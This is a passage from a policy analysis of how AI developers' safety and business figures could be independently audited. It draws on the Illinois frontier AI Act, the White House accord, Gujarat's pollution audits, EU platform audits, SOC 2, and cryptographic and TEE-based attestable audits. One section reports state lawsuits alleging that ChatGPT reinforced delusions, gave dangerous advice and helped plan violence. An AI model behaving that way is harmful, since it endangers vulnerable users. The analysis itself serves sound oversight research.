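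But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year. In some ways the Act is weaker than Gujarat's old system, because auditors need no certificate and developers never have to change auditors. The Act bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to favor the developer. The Act also doesn't define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two companies invest in their partnership on embedded evaluation. Nothing in the Act expressly stops auditors from reviewing controls they helped design, which accountants call a self-review threat.

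The developer also makes the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. It does exempt any unredacted copies and working papers they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters expected the state might sometimes get them, perhaps during an investigation.

Another provision allows the developer to protect its secrets by restricting the auditor's note-taking and copying and by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. This could make a proper audit difficult, because an auditor who left without adequate notes could not keep the kind of file that ISA 230 requires, from which another experienced auditor could follow the work. The developer could solve this by letting the auditor keep the file in a locked room at the company, but the developer would then have custody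 of any evidence against it.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that, while the bill was in committee, the Republican leader in the state Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from being the auditor. Legislators then required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. This probably rules out people with no relevant experience, but the Act creates no licence or register of auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that the law would make private auditors decide highly subjective questions about AI safety.

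### Which auditing standards?

The Act does little to make those questions less subjective. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names no standard. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for rules on auditing financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes these rules for audits of companies outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction. They cover how to check inventories and debts, but not how to decide whether a developer has adequately tested a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

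The AICPA's separate attestation standards would fit better, because they include rules for examining whether an organisation has complied with specified requirements. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 is a similar standard. Both cover how to gather evidence and word a conclusion, but an auditor would still need criteria for judging the safety work itself. Many of these would come from the developer's own framework. If the framework commits the developer to "rigorous testing" without defining the term, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the developer met that commitment.

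The Act also does not specify a level of assurance. The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", but one auditor could reach that conclusion after months of testing and another after a few interviews. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, but how much verification takes place will depend on choices that the Act leaves to the auditor and the client.

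Most of the figures that AI developers publish will stay outside the audit. The Act concerns catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The audit would not cover OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. It might cover Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research if the company used that estimate to argue that a catastrophic risk was low, because the section that auditors check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A training compute figure might matter mainly for deciding whether the Act applies.

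### Proposals to approve and register auditors

Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Virginia legislators considered a related bill, HB 797, in 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office dated June 2026, also has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

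A register would let a state exclude auditors who had falsified their work, but Gujarat already had that power and auditors there still invented readings. SB 813 would strongly reward developers for getting certified. If they could choose among several certifiers, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient, and certifiers would have a reason to be lenient. The attorney general would need evidence of how well each certifier worked, and unannounced repeat tests would be one way to get it.

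Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to using adequately qualified independent outside evaluators in addition to their own, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must take the additional uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but it leaves developers to judge who is suitable.

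### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

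This closely resembles how large companies organise their financial controls, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. The last layer could matter a lot, because an auditor who reports to independent directors can take a finding to them when executives dislike it. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

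The companies have since agreed to some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each aims to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

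Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, but an accountant should establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting an assurance engagement. The auditor could spend January planning the work or reviewing existing controls, but an auditor who helped write the new standards would later be checking their own advice.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the more basic criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if rules required accreditation. The criticism is still correct, because an evaluator who had designed a company's controls and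 agreed to examine only the safest of them would not obviously violate the accord as Mascellino describes it.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial relationships and have their own work independently reviewed. An industry body could set such rules under the accord, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The AICPA has also started to work with AIUC, which has its own certification standard for AI agents. Desai describes a joint offering that combines AIUC's certification with the AICPA's SOC 2, a common examination of a company's data controls, and includes new technical tests every quarter.

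A standards body run by developers would write the rules for checking its own members. Accountants lost control of the standards for auditing listed companies after Enron, even though they were writing rules for themselves rather than for their clients. Developers would be useful members of a standards body because they know the most about their systems. But unless evaluators and the people who rely on the reports could outvote them, the body would add little to what each company could write alone.

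### Applying the Gujarat results to AI

The table compares the main arrangements. Its entries for the accord are based on the published terms, and companies may do more than those terms require.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings |
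| US listed companies | Independent directors | The company | PCAOB inspectors |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, without payment from Anthropic | Other METR staff |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody with a specific duty to do so |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Not specified |

METR avoids the financial pressure that auditors in Gujarat faced under the old system, but it still depends on the developer for access. The Illinois auditors will have better legal access than METR but worse financial incentives. None of the arrangements for AI assigns auditors at random or has their tests independently repeated.

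A central pool would be the easiest part of the new system to copy. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the state's costs under the Act, and could collect auditors' fees in the same way. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Even the higher amount would be 0.12% of the annual revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold.

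Random assignment is harder with so few qualified evaluators. If only three organisations can do the work and one has a conflict of interest, the draw is between the other two. A draw would still prevent the developer from picking the friendlier one. Evaluators also need time to understand a company's systems, so a term of perhaps three years would make more sense than a new draw every year.

Backchecks would work better for some figures than for others. A factory's pollution can change within ten days, but a saved model does not change, so a second evaluator could rerun a benchmark under almost identical conditions. Other reviewers could check a safety rate by labeling a new sample from the same set of conversations, and training compute by tracing a different set of jobs through the logs. A second opinion on whether a catastrophic risk is "very low" would be much less useful, because a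 disagreement would not show which evaluator was wrong.

Rechecking a sample of results is also less likely to expose a dishonest auditor when there are few developers to audit. If an auditor has falsified ten results, independently rechecking 20% of all results has an 89% chance of catching at least one. If the auditor has falsified only one, the chance is 20%. Gujarat's auditors filed more than 13,000 readings over two years, so rechecks were likely to catch habitual cheating. One audit a year at each of six AI companies would produce only six main conclusions, and a 20% sample would cover about one of them. It would be better to recheck part of every audit, and always the results closest to a legal or internal limit.

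In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those with the most to fear from the regulator, so it also matters who receives the audit report. If an auditor finds that a developer's safety rate is wrong but nobody can make the company correct the figure or stop using it, a more honest audit may change very little.

### Liability for false safety statements

Courts can penalize companies that publish false figures, whether or not an auditor has reviewed them. The Illinois Act bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has similar bans. The Illinois ban does not apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under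 the circumstances.

Penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so someone who relied on a false statement cannot, though they may have a claim under other laws.

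The word "misleading" could cover statements that "false" does not. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Suppose a developer made a similar statement after that date, while privately estimating the speedup at 1.97 times and thinking the true value might exceed 2. The statement would be consistent with its best estimate, but a court would have to decide whether leaving out the uncertainty was misleading, and whether that mattered to the risk. Good records of how the developer reached its estimate would help it show good faith. A report from an independent practitioner might also help, unless the developer had ignored the practitioner's advice to publish the range.

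General consumer protection laws cover many more statements. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also accused the company of lying by claiming that ChatGPT is safe. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack.

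The courts have not yet decided these allegations. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that the states are relying on consumer protection laws, which long predate chatbots. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), adds that the states also complain about AI agents that hack computers. Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

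The sums at stake in state lawsuits could be far larger than under the new AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A lawsuit can also force a company to give the states internal documents, while evaluators have to negotiate for that kind of access. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and many settle before a court decides whether the company's statements were true.

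Liability may also lead cautious companies to publish fewer figures and more general claims. A lawyer could test OpenAI's 0.15% estimate against its logs, but would find it much harder to prove that a general claim about caring for users' safety was false. Laws could counter this by requiring particular figures under set criteria, as the EU does for training compute near its threshold, and by protecting honest estimates that turn out to be wrong.

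Auditors need some fear of liability too. The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results, but its penalties for audit failures apply only to the developer. If an auditor signed a report without doing the work, the state would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud. It could not revoke the auditor's licence, because the Act does not require one.

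## How assurance has worked for user counts, emissions and platform audits

Auditors of listed companies need licences, face inspections and can be sued, but their opinion covers only part of what those companies publish. It covers the accounts in an annual report but not other figures, such as numbers of users and customers. Most of the figures that AI developers publish are closer to these unaudited ones.

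### Where a financial audit stops

Auditors must read the rest of the annual report as well as the accounts. Under the international standard ISA 720, they look for material inconsistencies with the accounts and with what they learned during the audit, but give no opinion on this other information. In the United States, under the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, auditors similarly consider whether the other information is materially inconsistent with the accounts, but have "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate" it. An auditor should notice if a company reports 40% revenue growth when its accounts show 30%, but the accounts may contain nothing to compare with a claim about user growth.

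A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. An earlier PCAOB version of the rule for annual reports expressly excluded registration statements, which have their own rules. The banks that sell the shares usually ask the auditor for a comfort letter, which goes to them and not to investors. In it, the auditor compares selected numbers with the accounting records. Auditors are generally supposed to comment only on numbers from records that the company's financial controls cover. The square footage of a company's buildings is a standard example of a number they should not comment on, even though they could presumably measure it.

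### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor any other regulator has judged its accuracy. US rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited. The filing therefore mixes audited and unaudited figures.

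| Figure | What stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025 | The audit of the annual accounts |
| Revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Unaudited interim accounts |
| "Compute efficiency" of 2.08 in the second quarter | Anthropic's own formula, applied to unaudited accounts |
| More than 11,900 customers with revenue of at least $100,000 over twelve months | Anthropic's own count |
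| Net revenue retention of about 900% | Anthropic's own calculation |
| 5% to 7% of revenue from customers later found to have broken its usage policies | Anthropic's own estimate |

Some company-defined measures are easy to check. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that compute efficiency compares revenue with the cost of the data centres that run the models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter, so the ratio of revenue to computing costs was 1 / 0.48, or about 2.08. Anyone who trusts the quarterly accounts can confirm this ratio.

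The customer count, by contrast, depends on whether a corporate group with ten subsidiaries is one customer or ten, and only Anthropic has the customer list. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic may also depend on those companies to identify the final customers.

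Anthropic left another measure, Run-Rate Revenue, blank in both versions, but did define it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the formula as 28 days of usage revenue times 13, plus subscriptions times 12. The choice of period matters when a company is growing quickly. If revenue in three successive months was $100 million, $110 million and $121 million, the annual figure is $1,452 million using the last month times 12, and $1,324 million using the whole quarter times four. A practitioner could confirm either number, but an investor comparing two companies would need to know which formula each had used.

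The estimate that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers "later found" to have broken its rules resembles the safety rates that developers publish. That share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Someone with access to Anthropic's records could check which customers it had caught and what they had paid. But the estimate leaves out violators whom Anthropic never found, and a company that stopped looking for them would report a lower share.

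The law gives investors some protection for unaudited figures. Once a registration statement takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company over any material misstatement in it, including a false customer count. They can sue the auditor only over the parts the auditor certified.

### The SEC's 2020 guidance

The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* addresses what it calls key performance indicators and metrics, which fall between these two extremes. They include active users, sales per square foot and staff turnover. The guidance took effect in February 2020 and applies to the part of a filing where managers explain the company's results.

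KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) lists what the SEC generally expects companies to disclose with a metric: a clear definition, how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors, and how management uses it. Companies should also disclose important assumptions. If they change the method, they should consider explaining the reason and the effect, and may need to recalculate earlier figures. They must have controls to ensure the published numbers are accurate. The law firm Goodwin (2020) also notes the principle that published metrics should not differ materially from those managers use to run the company.

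That principle would be useful for AI developers, who often have better measurements than the ones they publish. But most of their figures appear in blog posts and model documentation, where the guidance does not apply. Even for metrics in filings, the SEC did not require an independent check. A company can follow the guidance by explaining its formula clearly and still apply it incorrectly.

### Facebook's viewing times

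Facebook made that kind of mistake for about two years. It told advertisers the average time that people spent watching their videos, which should have been the total viewing time divided by the number of people who started watching. Its software instead divided the total by the number who had watched for at least three seconds. If s is the share of viewers who lasted that long, then

reported average / true average = 1 / s.

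In 2016 Facebook told Publicis, a large advertising company, that it had probably overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60% to 80%. It had divided total viewing time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, instead of by everyone who started the video. An overstatement of that size implies that 56% to 63% of viewers watched for at least three seconds, so roughly two in five had left by then.

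Facebook disclosed the error in August 2016, on its help pages for advertisers. It became widely known a month later, when the Wall Street Journal reported what Publicis had told its clients. Advertisers sued and, after reading internal records, alleged that Facebook had known about the error for more than a year and that the overstatement was 150% to 900%. Facebook denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million.

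The audit of Facebook's accounts was very unlikely to catch this error. The averages appeared on advertisers' dashboards, and Facebook said that they had not affected its charges, so its reported revenue could still be correct. An assurance engagement on the averages themselves probably would have caught the error, because a practitioner who applied the published definition to the original viewing logs would have got a result about 40% lower. But if the practitioner had accepted an extract from which Facebook had already removed the short views, the recalculation would have produced the same wrong number.

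### Twitter's user counts

Twitter's errors were much smaller. In October 2017 it announced that it had overstated its monthly users since late 2014, because it had counted people who used some third-party apps and received login messages through Twitter's systems. In recent quarters it had overstated the total by one or two million users, out of more than 300 million. Twitter could not correct the earliest quarters because it had not kept the data.

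In April 2022 Twitter announced another counting error. Since 2019, when someone with several linked accounts used the main one, Twitter had counted all of them as active. It lowered its figure for daily users in the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million.

Twitter reported both errors itself, and an auditor might well have missed them. About 0.9% of the accounts in the later count should not have been included, so an auditor who checked 60 counted accounts at random would have had a 41% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing the counting code each time Twitter added a feature would have been a better way to find the problem.

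Twitter's error of two million users was only about 0.6% of its total in 2017, but it was arguably material because investors watched user growth and Twitter gained only four million users in the quarter after the error ended.

A third dispute was over Twitter's estimate that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company for $44 billion, argued in 2022 that the true share was much higher. According to court filings, Twitter's staff reviewed about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter. At a rate of 5%, the margin of error from sampling would be less than half a percentage point, so a bigger sample would have done little to settle the dispute. The two sides disagreed about what counted as spam and how well the reviewers could recognise it. Outsiders could not repeat the reviews because they relied on private account data. Musk completed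 the purchase before the trial, so the court never decided who was right.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later paid the accounting firm EY to test figures like these. In 2022 EY examined the numbers in Meta's report on harmful content for the last quarter of 2021, including estimates of how often users saw material that broke the rules. EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated them, in all material respects, under specified criteria. This is probably the closest precedent for assurance on an AI developer's safety rate, and it shows that accountants will give a positive opinion on this kind of figure. The opinion did not cover whether Meta's definition of hate speech was good.

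### Emissions and sustainability assurance

Greenhouse gas emissions have a longer history of assurance. Companies rarely measure emissions as they leave a chimney. They usually estimate them:

emissions = amount of activity × emissions per unit of activity.

A company that burns a million litres of diesel, at about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre, emits roughly 2,700 tonnes. A practitioner can check the litres against fuel bills and find out where the company got the 2.7 figure. The most common problems are omissions, such as a depot left out of the total, and emissions from suppliers, for which the company may have only industry averages.

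ISAE 3410 has been the international standard for assuring emissions figures since 2013. It sets out the procedures for limited and reasonable assurance side by side so that readers can compare them. Practitioners must tell readers that emissions figures are inherently uncertain, partly because the science behind the conversion factors is incomplete. They still give opinions because they assess whether the company applied its stated method properly.

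The choice of method can affect a reported figure more than any error. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of emissions from training its Llama 3.1 models based on the local electricity supply, and zero tonnes under another accepted method, which accounts for the renewable energy a company buys. A practitioner could correctly give a clean opinion on both figures.

ISSA 5000, a broader standard from the IAASB, will replace ISAE 3410. It covers any sustainability topic and both levels of assurance. Practitioners who are not accountants can use it if they follow comparable rules on ethics and quality. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so the first report under it for a company with a calendar financial year will cover 2027. Benchmark scores and training compute will mostly remain under the general standard, ISAE 3000.

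### Whether assurance improves accuracy

Companies that buy assurance differ from those that don't, so a difference in errors between assured and other reports may not be due to assurance. Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009), in *Assurance on Sustainability Reports*, examined 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published sustainability reports and found that larger companies, and those in industries with more visible effects on society, were more likely to buy assurance. A company with reliable records also has less to fear from an audit and pays less for one.

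This can make useless assurance look effective. Suppose 50 companies have good records and an average error of 5%, and another 50 have poor records and an average error of 20%. If 40 of the first group and ten of the second buy assurance that changes nothing, the average error is 8% among companies with assurance and 17% among those without it. A researcher who could not observe the quality of the records might conclude that assurance had roughly halved errors.

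Counting corrections can make companies with assurance look less accurate than others, because a company whose figures nobody checks may have no corrections on record even if its figures are wrong. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality*, found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate earlier figures. Practitioners probably found mistakes that would otherwise have stayed in the reports, but they could also have asked for new methods.

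Compulsory verification avoids part of the selection problem. *Integrity of Firms' Emissions Reporting in China's Early Carbon Markets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared companies' own emissions figures with the verified figures. In Beijing, the average gap fell from 17% in 2012 to 4% in 2014 and 2015. Verifiers made large changes in the first year, but the gap may have narrowed later because companies learned to report accurately or because verifiers learned to object less. In 2022, China's environment ministry accused four consulting companies of falsifying carbon data or helping others to falsify it.

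The Gujarat experiment remains the best evidence, because it assigned factories at random and sent a second team to measure their pollution. However, it compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show how much better an audit is than no audit. There is no evidence of comparable quality on assurance of corporate sustainability reports. Most of that work is limited assurance, which companies buy from a firm they choose.

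### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The nearest precedent for auditing AI developers is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to society (Article 34), reduce those risks (Article 35), and hire an independent auditor every year (Article 37). As under the Illinois law, the company picks and pays the auditor.

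Self-reported user counts decide which companies are covered by the EU's rules for very large online platforms. The online clothes shop Zalando reported 83 million monthly users, but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the rest had not seen offers from outside sellers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million, because Zalando could not show which users had seen those offers. AI developers publish such counts too. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025.

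The Commission requires reasonable assurance, a higher level than most companies get for their sustainability reports. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Nineteen platforms and search engines published audit reports in the first round, at the end of 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that overall opinions were negative for 18 of them, all except Wikipedia. For the second round, a year later, Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (Stripchat, a pornographic site). Two other reports had not appeared.

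Results were much better for individual obligations than for platforms as a whole. The table gives the shares reported by the accounting firm KPMG (2026), which must refer to individual obligations, given how many platforms failed overall.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible. If a platform has 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of passing all 50 is under 5%. Readers learn very little from "negative" alone about how badly a platform did, and they can't tell from "79% positive" alone whether the failures concerned a missing contact address or the protection of children.

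Auditors sometimes gave no conclusion. KPMG (2025) found disclaimers among the first-round reports, and in its later analysis the firm wrote that the Commission's own investigations had constrained overall conclusions. Auditors may be reluctant to judge conduct that the regulator is still examining, but readers are likely to care most about that conduct.

Disclaimers can also make the totals look better. The percentages in the table add up to 100 in both rounds, so they seem to leave disclaimers out. If auditors would have judged 11 of 100 obligations negatively but disclaimed five of those 11, only six of the remaining 95 conclusions would be negative, or about 6%. That drop from 11% to about 6% would be as large as the improvement between the rounds. KPMG's figures are not enough to tell whether this happened.

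Researchers' main complaint is that auditors largely checked procedure when they judged platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (DSA Observatory, 2025), which covers all 19 first-round reports, concludes that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to some countermeasure, and had paperwork that met the law's formal requirements. A platform could pass such checks with a countermeasure that did nothing. Most conclusions on these two duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones.

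The law made this outcome likely because it does not define how much a platform must reduce a risk. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes*, platforms interpreted terms differently. Many wrote their own benchmarks for compliance. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of these benchmarks among the useful parts of the reports. Publication lets outsiders see which standard an auditor used, but two platforms with the same audit opinion may have met quite different standards.

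It is also unclear how much the audits have added to enforcement. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had published preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the first audit reports.

### Assurance over controls

Many AI companies already have one kind of assurance, a SOC 2 report. An accountant examines the company's controls over security and sometimes over privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Business customers ask for these reports before they trust a supplier with their data.

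An accountant can confirm that a company's controls work without confirming the figures that depend on them. Suppose an accountant confirms that engineers at an AI developer need a manager's approval to change the training logs. This makes a total based on those logs more credible, and in the audit risk model it would justify a lower control risk. But the accountant has not added up the logs, and managers with a reason to hide a training run could approve the change themselves.

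The tests behind such a report are also limited. If the accountant checks 25 changes and finds that managers approved every one, up to 11% of all changes could still be unapproved, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for a customer worried about general carelessness, but it gives little assurance to someone worried about a single deletion.

The 2026 pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's certification standard, goes somewhat further because it includes quarterly technical tests. AIUC-1 has requirements in areas including harmful outputs, security and reliability, so a certificate involves some evidence of how an agent behaves. A developer that published "our agent leaks data in 0.02% of sessions" would still need separate assurance on that number, because the certificate would show that the agent had met the standard's requirements, which might not include a rate.

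### Power's argument

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, predicted much of this in *The Audit Society* (1997). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and the public want proof that organisations do complicated things well, such as teaching or protecting patients.
2. Nobody can easily define or observe success in these activities, so auditors examine the organisation's systems for managing them.
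3. Organisations then produce the records that auditors need. In some, the paperwork has little to do with the real work. In others, the work itself changes to suit the audit.
4. The audit reassures people, although it has provided little evidence that the activity is any better.
5. When something goes wrong anyway, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

The DSA audits fit the second step almost exactly. According to Deloitte, the best results in the first round were for the obligations to have a point of contact for authorities and a compliance function. Both are easy to audit, but they are also easy to fulfil, so the good results do not prove that auditors avoided harder questions. The procedural checks of risk assessments are stronger evidence for Power's argument, because the risk assessment obligations were supposed to be central to the law. SOC 2 also fits, because it is designed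 to examine controls.

The fourth step fits the platform audits less well. Auditors gave nearly every platform a negative overall opinion, even though the platforms were paying them, and such opinions are unlikely to reassure readers. Gujarat is harder to reconcile with Power's argument. The old audits there were empty rituals of the kind he describes, but auditors, often from the same firms, reported much more honestly under the new rules, so the ritual was not inevitable.

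The Gujarat audits covered a quantity that a second team could measure again, unlike audits under the DSA. Facebook's viewing times and Twitter's count of accounts could also be measured again, and in both cases a routine check of the right records could have found the error. Power's argument therefore seems most accurate where success has no agreed measure. In AI, it would apply more to an audit of whether a developer has "adequately" managed a risk than to an audit of training compute. The argument also suggests that combining the two is risky, because auditors may spend their time on the figures they can recompute and accept a well-written document for the rest.

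## Cryptographic and hardware records as an audit trail

Figures are easiest to audit when someone can recompute them, but AI developers rarely want to hand over the materials this requires, such as model weights and logs. Cryptographers and chipmakers have developed several ways for an outsider to check a computation without seeing everything that went into it. The resulting records could replace some of the trust that practitioners now place in a company's files.

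Remote attestation, one of these tools, is a signed report from a chip about what software it is running. The name invites confusion with an attestation engagement in accounting, but remote attestation involves no practitioner, opinion or judgement about materiality. A practitioner could still use the report as evidence.

### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, the hash. Anyone with the file can compute its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its training log on 1 March therefore commits itself to that log. A practitioner who receives the log in September can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing a single digit in the log would produce a different hash.

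The hash of a large, unpredictable file, such as a model's weights, reveals practically nothing about the file. But an outsider could work out a benchmark score from its hash by hashing every number from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the score before hashing and revealing that number only to the practitioner.

A developer can also reveal one log entry without the others by using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To show that an entry was in the log, the developer reveals it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a log with a billion entries, that takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. This would help with tracing, because if a cloud company's bill shows a job on 14 May, the practitioner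 can ask for the matching entry and check it against the published hash.

The date's reliability depends on where the developer publishes the hash. A developer could replace a hash on its own website, so it should send the hash to the practitioner or to a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.

A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but it does not show that the record was accurate to begin with. If the log contains a mislabelled job, the commitment preserves the wrong label. Daily commitments still make cheating harder, because the developer has to falsify the log before it knows which questions a practitioner will ask.

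### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what runs inside. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software a TEE has loaded. When the TEE starts, a secure chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected.

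Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used TEEs to run safety benchmarks for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. Their design has three steps:

1. The developer can first load its model into a TEE that makes a smaller version with less precise numbers. The TEE signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. A fresh TEE receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test and publishes the result, with a signature that links it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
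3. A user's prompt goes to another TEE, which loads the model only if its hash matches the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The audit keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the auditor. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with its weights reduced to 4-bit numbers. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), toxic conversations and text summarisation.

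| | TEE on a CPU | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
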